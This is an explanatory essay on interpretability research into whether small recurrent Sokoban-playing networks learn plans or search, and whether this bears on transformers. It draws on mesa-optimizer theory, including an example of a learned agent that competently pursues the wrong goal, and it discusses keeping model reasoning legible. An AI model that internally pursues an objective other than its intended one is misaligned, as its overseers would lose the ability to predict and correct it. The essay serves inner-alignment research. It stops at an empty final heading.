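# Does search learned by recurrent toy networks tell us anything about fixed-depth transformers?

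## Why might search found in a recurrent toy network not carry over to a transformer?

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs score well on some task. Nobody writes down the resulting algorithm, so finding out how a trained network produces its outputs requires examining its internals. Researchers have done this with small networks that solve mazes or play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. In some of these networks, they found sequences of future moves represented well before the network makes them, and signs of something like search.

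Most of these small networks are recurrent, meaning that they run the same layers repeatedly on a state they keep. Most large language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers once. The obvious objection to applying the toy results to large models is that large models can't iterate as the toy networks do. How strong this objection is depends on what search needs and which part of recurrence provides it.

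### Plans and search

People use "planning" loosely for both having a plan and searching for one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search is a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The evaluation can be a crude rule of thumb, but the network must represent competing plans and choose among them.

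A network can iterate and hold a plan without having searched for it. Suppose a maze has a corridor from the start to a junction, where the left branch runs three squares to a wall and the right branch runs five squares to the exit. The plan is "forward to the junction, then right for five squares." A search would trace both branches, score the left one as a failure and the right one as a success, and keep the right one. Another method repeatedly closes any square, other than the start and the exit, that has walls or closed squares on three sides. This closes the left branch from its tip inward in three rounds and leaves only the route open. It produces the same plan without comparing candidates, though a longer dead end takes more rounds.

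Evidence for a plan is also easier to get than evidence for search. Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan causally represented if it passes two tests. First, a probe, a simple model trained to read one chosen fact from a network's internal activity, must recover the future actions with decent accuracy. Second, an intervention, an edit to that activity, must change the actions to match. Neither test shows how the network produced the plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter definition, under which a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The second condition makes this kind of planning close to what FAR AI calls search.

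### Why it matters whether networks learn to search

Much of the safety interest in learned search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. When training produces a network that also runs its own search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because its human designer, not the cap, searched for a good shape.

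The network's objective may differ from the one it was scored on in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with the second objective would navigate competently to the red objects. An agent that relied on reflexes might fail to navigate the new maze at all, whereas one that searches can still navigate well but pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that powerful optimization could arise in a system whose programmers never intended it.

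When would training produce such a thing? Part of their answer concerns the task. Suppose an environment comes in *N* different versions, each needing its own strategy, and let *P* be the total optimization effort that training can spend. Building a network that performs *x* units of search when it runs costs *f(x)* of that effort, and the remainder goes into reflexes, spread thinly across all the versions. The effort that benefits any one version is then

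(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

and training should favour the *x* that makes this largest. If the cost is simply *c* times *x*, the sum grows with *x* whenever *N* is larger than *c*: search pays once there are enough versions to cover the price of building it. The authors themselves call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Still, the pull it describes comes from the variety of the task, and nothing in the formula mentions recurrence. A transformer trained on a vast range of text would feel it too.

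Architecture also matters, because it limits what a network can learn. A lookup table that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however diverse the task. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find an algorithm that searches when the class of models can implement a wider range of algorithms, and they name recurrent networks as an architecture that seems "more likely to produce mesa-optimizers". They think memory matters too, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. They also conjecture, and label this speculative, that the shallowest possible circuit for solving a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. The argument that recurrence matters grew out of this reasoning, which dates from 2019 and had no experiments behind it.

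### Recurrent networks, forward passes and serial depth

A feed-forward network computes each of its layers once, in order. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to a state, and the output of each round becomes part of the input to the next. Using the same parameters in several layers or iterations is called weight tying.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens (the attention step) and then processes each token separately. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which the model appends to the text before running again. During a pass, layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed at earlier tokens, but not what layer 21 computed there. A later layer's result can get back to the first layer only as a written token, so a model that writes out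 a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in ordinary text) can take more steps than a single pass allows.

Serial depth is the number of layers that must be computed one after another before an output. A wide layer can do a huge amount of computation but still counts as one step. Counting layers is a bit rough because layers vary in how much they do, so *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) breaks the network down into elementary operations on one or two numbers. It defines depth as the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

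On that measure, the gap between the two architectures widens as the input grows. For a transformer with *L* layers and internal vectors of length *D*, reading *T* tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the depth of a pass at the order of *L*(log *T* + log *D*). If recurrent layers carry a state from token to token, the bound becomes (*L* + *T*) log *D*. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs. Making the text ten times as long adds three or four operations per layer to the transformer's bound, but multiplies the recurrent bound by nearly ten when there are many more tokens than layers.

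### The barrier argument

With these terms in place, the case against carrying the toy results over to transformers looks like this:

1. The networks in which researchers found plans, and perhaps search, iterate: they apply the same layers many times to a state they keep.
2. A transformer does not iterate within a forward pass.
3. The iteration is what made the search possible, or at least what made it likely that training would find it.
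4. So the toy findings are weak evidence, or none, that a transformer searches within a forward pass.

People tend to leave the third premise unstated, and most of the dispute is really about it.

In the first premise, it is safer to claim that the network plans than that it searches. Bush and colleagues think their agent's planning strongly resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied the same kind of agent, report with low confidence that it does not generate and compare multiple plans. If they are right, there was no search to carry over, but the process of forming a plan and refining it might transfer.

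The second premise holds for the standard transformer design, in which the depth available between written tokens is proportional to the number of layers (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). It no longer holds for every transformer. In September 2026, Fortune covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times in one pass. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues also quote the company's chief scientist as placing the depth of its current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so by OpenAI's own account the amount of iteration is modest.

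The third premise is false if it means that a network of fixed depth can't search at all. If a recurrent network runs for 30 rounds, laying those rounds end to end as separate layers produces a feed-forward network that computes exactly the same thing. A weaker version of the premise may still hold, which is that for any fixed depth, some problems require more steps in sequence than the network can perform. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to results in complexity theory to this effect and infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass, though this allows for some planning.

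The weak version of the objection is that training may not find a fixed-depth network that searches, even if one exists. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue reachability. Training changes the weights through small local improvements, so a search algorithm that is useful only once most of its parts are in place may never appear. Settling this takes experiments on trained networks, because theorems about what circuits can compute don't establish what training will find.

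### Three things that "recurrent" bundles together

Even if the third premise is true, "iteration" covers several properties, and a transformer lacks some more than others. The Sokoban agent combines these properties. It is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, written DRC(*D*,*N*), which applies a stack of *D* recurrent layers *N* times for each move in the game. Each pass through the stack is called a tick. The much-studied DRC(3,3) therefore computes nine layers in sequence before each move, and it keeps its state from one move to the next.

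The difference people usually have in mind is that a recurrent network can increase its serial depth at test time. In a thinking step, the experimenter shows a DRC agent the same position again without carrying out its action, which gives DRC(3,3) nine more layers of computation. If this difference is what matters, a fixed-depth transformer should solve problems up to some length and fail on longer ones, and extra depth from more layers, loops or written reasoning should raise that limit. On problems below the limit, a transformer should be able to do what the toy agents do. Six thinking steps and the first ordinary step come to 63 layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts modern frontier models at probably around 100. The comparison is loose because a transformer layer and a layer of the Sokoban agent do different work, but it suggests that a large transformer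 has enough steps for puzzles of this size, even though it can't add more for bigger ones.

Weight tying would matter because it lets a network learn a step such as "extend the route by one square" once and apply it everywhere. A network without tied weights must learn the step separately in each layer that needs it, and few training examples may require it in the later layers. Hubinger and colleagues count weight sharing among the constraints that push training towards simple, compressed solutions, and they regard search as one such solution. If tying is what produces search, then of two networks of equal depth, the tied one should learn an iterative procedure and the untied one a collection of special cases. Looping the same block in a transformer would then close the gap, even for a fixed number of rounds, but adding more ordinary layers would not.

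Search may also depend on the state that the network carries from one time step to the next. A DRC agent can begin a plan on its first move and improve it for the rest of the level, whereas an agent without memory has to rebuild its plan from the board at every move. If this memory is what matters, wiping the agent's state between moves should damage its plans even when it gets plenty of ticks per move. An agent with a single tick per move should still plan as long as it keeps its memory, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC agents without the extra ticks. A transformer language model can do some of this. It can reuse what its lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but it can't feed a finished result back in at the bottom except by writing it out as tokens.

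The three are hard to separate in practice. A carried state also adds serial depth, because each move's computation builds on the previous move's. Running extra rounds at test time makes sense only if the weights are tied. An experiment that compares a recurrent network with a non-recurrent one therefore usually changes all three at once.

### Who draws the inference, and how cautiously

The boldest wording comes from FAR AI, which called its Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer when releasing it in 2024 and offered it as a model organism for research on inner alignment, the problem of getting a network's own objective to match the one it was trained on. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice because they are easy to keep and similar enough to other species for the results to carry over. The paper is more guarded and recommends the network as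 a model organism for learned planning. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the accompanying blog post by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), invites others to study the agents but concedes that the details of the internal planning process "remain mysterious". *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a slide deck by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, returns to the stronger claim with the subtitle "a mesa-optimizer model organism". It concludes that the agent is a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer because the team can identify its plans, its model of how moves change the board, and "sort of a value function". The qualifier "sort of" matters because, under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer has to search against an objective that it represents.

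Calling a network a model organism implies that it is useful for research, and part of that usefulness doesn't depend on transformers. The slides describe the aim as reliably telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. This is much easier to practise on a network with 1.28 million parameters than on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million. The methods could transfer to transformers even if the search algorithm doesn't. But the biological analogy also suggests that the toy network and transformers share internal mechanisms, and the slides contain no evidence of this from a transformer.

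When these researchers mention language models, they mostly mean models that reason in writing. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans to the self-corrections that DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, writes in its chain of thought. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the agent's use of extra thinking time to language models that reason better when they spend more computation at test time. In both comparisons the language model also iterates, by writing tokens and reading them back, so the barrier argument hardly applies. It does apply to extending the findings from a recurrent agent to a single forward pass, but neither group claims to have shown that they extend that far. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second small game and in a Sokoban agent without recurrence, but say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic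 environment "remains unanswered". They list the role of architecture among the questions for future work.

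## What did researchers find inside recurrent agents that play Sokoban?

A standard Sokoban level in this research is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. A box in a corner can't be pushed out, and a box in the wrong corridor can cut the player off from much of the level. Researchers use the game to test planning because one bad push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake is obvious.

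Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the DRC agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to find out whether a network could learn to plan without being designed to. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays and receives rewards and penalties, and its weights are adjusted to raise the total. The agent isn't given the rules, a simulator for trying out moves, or a search procedure. In the version that FAR AI later retrained, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every move.

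### How DRC(3,3) computes a move

1. An encoder turns the picture of the board into 32 numbers for each square. It consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, so a square's numbers depend only on that square and its surroundings.
2. Three ConvLSTM layers process the result in order. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with gates, which are learned controls on how much old memory to keep and how much new content to write. A ConvLSTM keeps a separate memory for every square and updates it with 3 by 3 filters. Each layer reads the encoded board, the output of the layer before it and its own earlier output.
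3. The third layer's output goes back into the first layer for the next tick. The three layers have different weights, but each keeps its weights from tick to tick.
4. A 3 by 3 filter can pass information only one square at a time, so the network also has a shortcut called pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and the maximum of each channel (one of the 32 numbers, viewed across the whole board), mixes them and gives the result to every square at the next tick. Guez and colleagues found that removing this shortcut slowed early learning but did not change final performance.
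5. After the third tick, a small ordinary network reads the whole grid and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the reward still to come. The ConvLSTM memories stay as they are and become the starting point for the next move.

Every square on the board has its own place in the agent's memory. If the agent holds a plan, researchers may therefore be able to draw it on a map of the level. This is a big advantage over studying a language model, whose activations have no such layout.

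### The behavioural evidence

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, counting an agent as planning if it generalised to new situations, learned from modest amounts of data and benefited from extra thinking time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary levels it had never seen. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, yet its performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven.

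The thinking test used harder "medium" levels, which a smaller DRC agent had failed in ten attempts. The researchers wiped this smaller agent's memory before every move, but it still solved about 95% of ordinary levels. Making the full agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of the medium levels raised its performance by about 5%. An agent built from ordinary LSTM layers, which lack the grid-shaped memory, gained nothing from the extra steps, so recurrence alone did not produce the effect.

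Later papers give the gain as 4.7% but disagree about how much thinking produced it. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the 2019 paper's gain to six thinking steps, whereas *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as seeing the first observation ten times. The 4.7% figure does not appear in the 2019 text. It may come from FAR AI's own retrained agent, since the 2024 paper supports it with a graph of that agent's success rate.

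Better performance with extra thinking time is indirect evidence of planning. The agent's memory starts each level blank, so even a network that doesn't plan might need a few rounds of computation to settle.

### Reading the plan with probes

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent with this kind of memory would plan square by square, so they looked inside it for two facts about each square that such a plan would contain. "Agent Approach Direction" is the side from which the player will next step onto the square. "Box Push Direction" is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent will do later, so neither is visible on the board.

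They then trained linear probes to recover these facts from the agent's memory. The smallest probe had 160 parameters and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square. Because a probe might compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from memory, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. Adding the neighbouring squares to the probe's input barely helped, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square.

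The plan also improves with thinking time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan increasingly matched what the agent later did. They also checked the agent every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

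To test whether the plan drives behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes are for the player in Agent-Shortcut levels and for a box in Box-Shortcut levels. A probe has a vector for each answer it can give, and adding that vector to the memory at a square pushes the stored plan towards that answer. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route, and repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

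| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut | Random vectors | Box-Shortcut | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits gave a direction only for the start of the long route, and the agent had to supply the rest. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded plan had switched to the long route within four steps. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. The results with random vectors also vary greatly from one set of vectors to the next. All 200 levels of each type are variants of 25 handmade ones.

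Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on the hardest standard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the memory so that the probe gave a different direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures involved pushes that would obviously have made the level unsolvable, such as driving a box against a wall when its target lay elsewhere. They therefore also calculated a best-case success rate of 82.5%, which counts a case as a success if the edit works for at least one alternative direction that avoids such a deadlock. Edits toward bad moves often fail, perhaps because each edit changes one square and leaves the rest of the stored plan contradicting it.

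Editing the player's own planned direction worked much less often, in 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best. The tests differ, which may explain why this looks inconsistent with the Agent-Shortcut results. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the player can walk freely to the boxes. The 2025 study found that the stored player moves matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, so the box plan controls the agent much of the time.

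### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Every move lowers its score, so training should have removed this habit unless it helped. They argue that pacing gives the agent more time to compute, since each extra move adds nine layers of computation before an irreversible push.

The researchers found 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five moves. On hard levels, the decoded plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the same point in episodes without one (a score of 51% against 68%), and it then improved about 60% faster per move. Hard positions could explain this pattern, so the researchers also intervened. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When they replaced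 a cycle that was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves it would otherwise have made after the cycle, for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

The researchers also trained new agents that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited instead of pacing, while the total time they spent waiting or pacing stayed about the same. The researchers accept that some cycles are probably accidents, but the results together are hard to explain unless pacing is somehow linked to an unfinished plan.

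The delay helps because it prevents greedy play. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four moves too early, often blocking the other boxes.

### How the network builds a plan

In the path-channels paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels in the agent's three layers (32 in each) and found that they could read much of the plan without a probe. A typical path channel stands for one direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from there. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the agent can plan to push one box down from a square now and another box right from it later. After the first push, the plan for the second moves into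 the short-term channel.

The team classed 59 channels as path channels and 37 as something else, such as markers for targets. To check this division, they erased what a group of channels carried over from the previous step and recomputed it from the latest observation alone. Resetting the path channels this way cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the path group is larger, they also reset 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

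Of the three properties that the word "recurrent" combines, the agent in this experiment kept all its ticks and its shared weights and lost only part of its carried memory, yet its play collapsed. DRC(3,3) therefore depends on the plan it carries forward from earlier moves. But the small agent that Guez and colleagues trained without such a memory still solved most ordinary levels, so this dependence may come from how DRC(3,3) learned to play rather than from Sokoban itself.

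The weights that connect the path channels show how the plan grows:

- **Starting points.** The encoder writes positive values into path channels next to boxes, targets and the player.
- **Extension.** Filters that the authors call plan-extension kernels copy a value to the next square. If the plan is to push a box right from one square, a forward kernel strengthens "right" at the square to its right, where the box would land. A backward kernel works in the opposite direction, from the target towards the box. Other kernels turn corners, with smaller weights, so the plan tends to run straight until something blocks it.
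- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels copy these negative values back along the route, erasing it from the blocked end and letting another route take over.
- **Winner takes all.** Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, each one suppresses the others. The strongest survives.

Further channels pick out the part of the plan at the player's position, and the output network turns it into a move.

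The researchers tested the pruning step on a 20 by 20 level in which the plan runs into a wall and has to back up. When they flipped the negative values at the wall to positive, the plan went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit stopped a path from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Short-term channels also use negative values to choose between directions, which helps explain the lower figure.

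The researchers found the same general structure in four more agents trained from different random starting weights. In the main agent, the winner-takes-all connections appeared between 10 and 19 million steps into a training run of 2 billion. Training this design therefore seems to reach this solution reliably and early.

### A small grid worked by hand

The following grid shows pruning with invented numbers and much simpler rules than the real network's. The box is on A, the target is T and # marks a wall. In this example, the player can always get behind the box.

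```
A  B  #
C  #  #
D  E  T
```

Pushing right from A leads to B and then into a wall. Pushing down twice and right twice reaches the target. "Right at A" is the strength of the plan to push the box right from A, and the other labels work the same way. The box gives both directions at A a starting value of 1. The target gives "right at E" a starting value of 1, because that push would land the box on it. The wall to the right of B has a fixed value of −2. Each round adds to every other value the previous round's values for the steps just before and just after it on its route, keeping the result between −2 and 2.

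| Round | Right at A | Right at B | Down at A | Down at C | Right at D | Right at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In round 1, "right at B" starts at 0, gains 1 from "right at A" and loses 2 to the wall, which leaves −1. A round later, that −1 reaches A and cancels the plan to push right. Meanwhile, the chain from the box has reached C and the chain from the target has reached D, so the two have met. They strengthen each other in round 2, and the only plan left at A is to push down.

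Suppose the top route also led to the target and was equally long. Pruning would then remove neither route and would leave both directions at A positive. Suppose also that "down" starts slightly ahead, at 1.1 to 1.0, and that in each round each value becomes twice itself minus the other value. The values become 1.2 and 0.9, then 1.5 and 0.6, and in the next round "right" falls below zero. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the real agent on a level with two equally good routes and saw a slight lead grow in this way over the first two moves. When they deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

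### Is this search?

The disagreement over search is about whether the agent evaluates competing plans and chooses among them. Bush and colleagues think it searches from both ends because they watched decoded plans grow, several at a time. They also saw plans change in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down into a corridor by the shortest route, which would have stopped the player from getting behind the box to push it along. Within a few ticks, the agent replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. This evidence is striking, but it consists of examples, mostly from levels designed to make the plans easy to see.

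In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that their agent did not search. They also saw plans change, but they found no two plans present at once and no mechanism for deciding between them. A probe trained to find a value for each plan failed. The thinking time a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. The A* result is weak evidence either way, because levels that are hard for A* need not be hard for a search that works in parallel from both ends.

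The path-channels paper supplies much of what was missing. The agent's memory can hold two routes for the same box at once, and winner-takes-all connections choose between them. The extension kernels also contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box ends up after a push and use negative values to mark pushes that can't happen. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the process as bidirectional search and match its parts to the components of a standard search algorithm.

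Whether the agent evaluates its plans remains doubtful. Pruning needs no comparison between plans and resembles closing off dead ends in a maze. Winner-takes-all compares routes, but only by their strength at one square, which is a poor guide to how good a route is. The researchers showed this with a level that had one route of 13 squares and one of 7. When they wrote both routes into the agent's memory, each two squares short of the target, the agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter. Normally it takes short routes because they connect first. Nothing in the path channels reflects the penalty for each move that was used in training.

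The agent generates competing partial plans, rejects routes that run into walls, and selects among the rest. It does not seem to estimate how much reward each route will bring and pick the best. Whether this counts as search depends on whether evaluation requires scoring each plan's outcome or only a crude test of whether a route connects. The crude test seems sufficient to me for describing the algorithm as search, since plenty of ordinary search programs stop at the first route that works. However, the 2025 paper also repeats the claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, which would require it to represent an objective, and the evidence for that is much weaker. The paper describes the path values as similar to a value function but lists several ways in which they differ from one.

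The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the plan. The researchers add that a different architecture, such as a transformer, might learn a different algorithm.

### Where the plans run out

If the agent has learned a general method, it should work on bigger levels when given more time. The ConvLSTM layers can run on a board of any size, but the output network accepts only 10-by-10 inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small set of probes that read off the next move. The probes agreed with the original network on 77.9% of moves in medium-difficulty levels. The modified agent solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes it had seen in training. Overall, it solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions,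 compared with 221 of 486 that fit within the original size.

Zig-zag levels have one long winding route and almost nothing to decide. The agent solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it had. According to the 2025 study, it failed because path values fade as the kernels copy them from square to square. In a very large level, the plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares. The agent was trained on small boards, so its kernels had become only strong enough for boards of that size.

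So on these levels, DRC(3,3) gained nothing from recurrence letting it run for unlimited steps. How far it could plan depended on how well its learned step kept working when repeated.

Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to partly repair the agent. Without retraining it, they multiplied the weights that maintain its memory by a constant so that path values would last longer. Their paper is inconsistent about the constant. The main text says that a factor of 1.4 solved a 40 by 40 level, but the appendix says that a factor of 1.2 did, and that it also solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. The appendix also shows that with a factor of 1.4 on a 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and could not back out, while values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step.

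## Did networks without recurrence learn plans in the same game?

Both groups that looked inside DRC agents also trained a Sokoban agent without recurrence and reported the results in appendices. These experiments are the most direct tests of the barrier argument in the toy setting, because they remove the iteration but keep the same game and training method. If plans depend on iteration, the agents without recurrence shouldn't have plans.

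Each agent is a residual network (ResNet), a stack of blocks that each compute a change and add it to their input. A later block can therefore correct part of what earlier blocks produced without changing the rest. The layers are convolutional, like the DRC's, but each has its own weights. The network runs through them once per move, and nothing it computes carries over to the next move.

### How well the nine-block network plays

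Taufeeque and colleagues took their ResNet design from the 2019 DeepMind paper. The ResNet has nine blocks of three convolutional layers, for a total of 27 layers in sequence. It has 3.07 million parameters, compared with 1.29 million for DRC(3,3). They trained both networks for 2 billion steps with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of levels each network solved at different points in training, based on one run of each.

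| Training steps | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC(3,3), ordinary levels | ResNet, medium levels | DRC(3,3), medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8 | 95.4 | 18.6 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 93.1 | 97.9 | 39.7 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 95.4 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 97.9 | 99.3 | 59.4 | 76.6 |

The recurrent network, DRC(3,3), is better than the ResNet throughout training, but much of its advantage comes from learning faster. Its lead on medium levels shrinks from 29 percentage points to 17 over the run, and the ResNet is still improving at the end. The ResNet takes ten times as long to solve 95.4% of ordinary levels, but when each network reaches that score, they solve similar shares of medium levels (50.0% for the ResNet and 47.9% for the DRC). When each solves 97.9% of ordinary levels, the DRC leads by 7 points on medium ones, so slower learning doesn't explain the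 whole gap.

The results on the medium levels also need careful interpretation, because Guez and colleagues chose levels that their small memoryless agent failed to solve. That agent, a DRC(1,1), was in effect a very shallow network without recurrence. The ResNet solves most of these levels, so depth clearly helps even without recurrence. But levels that one memoryless agent failed to solve may be unusually hard for other memoryless agents too, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

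The 2019 comparison supports the same conclusion. After a billion steps, the ResNet solved 96% of ordinary levels and a plain convolutional network solved 92%, against 99% for DRC(3,3). Both nonrecurrent networks did much better in this game than a recurrent agent that also had three layers and three ticks but used flat LSTM layers instead of grid-shaped ones. That agent solved only 74%.

### A plan rebuilt at every move

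Playing well doesn't require a plan, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the ResNet too. On medium levels, the probe's F1 score was 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for the equivalent probe on DRC(3,3). F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of real pushes that the probe finds.

The two scores are close but not strictly comparable, because the DRC's score comes from the hard levels and the ResNet probe used 1,024 numbers at each square, compared with 192 for the DRC probe. At 50 steps ahead, the ResNet probe predicted about 80% of moves, while the DRC probe predicted at least 90%.

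DRC(3,3) improves its plan over the first few moves of a level. The ResNet has to work out its plan again from the board at every move, and Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that its plan doesn't improve over the episode. It improves within a single move instead. When they trained a separate probe on each block, the scores rose over the first four blocks and peaked at 63.9%. Because this is so far below the 84.5% scored by a combined probe on all nine blocks, they think different layers work out different parts of the plan. The gap also suggests that the combined score slightly overstates how much of the plan the network can use at any one block, since each block receives only what the previous one passes on.

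The paper's introduction describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the appendix reports no interventions on this network. The ResNet's plan has passed only the prediction test, the first of the paper's two tests for a causally represented plan.

The missing test matters because activations can predict an agent's moves without containing a plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five moves of several Sokoban agents, counting a prediction as correct only if all five moves were right. Access to the agent's activations helped moderately for both a DRC agent and a convolutional agent that they had classed in advance as non-planning. They suggest that the activations may store a plan, or may describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. Their experiment could not show which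 explanation was right, and they had trained both agents for only 25 million steps.

### A deeper network, block by block

Bush and colleagues intervened on their ResNet, which has 24 blocks of two convolutional layers each, or 48 layers in sequence. They trained it for 250 million steps. They probed every block separately for box pushes and the player's route, using small probes that each read a single square.

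The box plan became easier to read up to about block 10, and the player's route up to about block 16. After these points, both became harder to read. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how the boxes should move and then what the player has to do. The last blocks only have to produce one move, so the later decline doesn't necessarily mean that the network discards its plan.

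They also drew the decoded box plan at each of the first ten blocks, for the opening position of four levels. In one level, the first block's plan had both left-hand boxes going to the same target. That target was the only feasible one for the upper box. A few blocks later, the plan had the lower box going to a different target. Plans grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, as in the DRC. By block 10, the network had a working plan in two of the four levels.

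Bush and colleagues ran the interventions on the same levels with a short and a long route, again using random vectors as a comparison. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four to get an effect. Edits to the first block were very successful in both types of level. In later blocks, edits to the player's route worked better than edits to box routes, which fits the idea that the network plans the box routes first.

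The edits' success at the first block is a little odd, because the probes read the plan less accurately there than in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block forms a draft plan, which is easy to change because later blocks haven't refined it yet. But an edit this early might also work by corrupting the information about the board that later blocks receive. If the vector for "never push a box here" resembles the signal for an obstacle, later blocks would plan around it, and the edit could work even if the first block held no plan.

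Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The appendix gives no solve rate for the agent, so it is hard to judge how well it played. Nobody has traced the ResNet's weights as Taufeeque and colleagues later did for the DRC's route-extending filters. There is fairly good evidence that these networks form and revise plans, but only a few pictures support the claim that they compare plans and select among them.

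### Counting the layers

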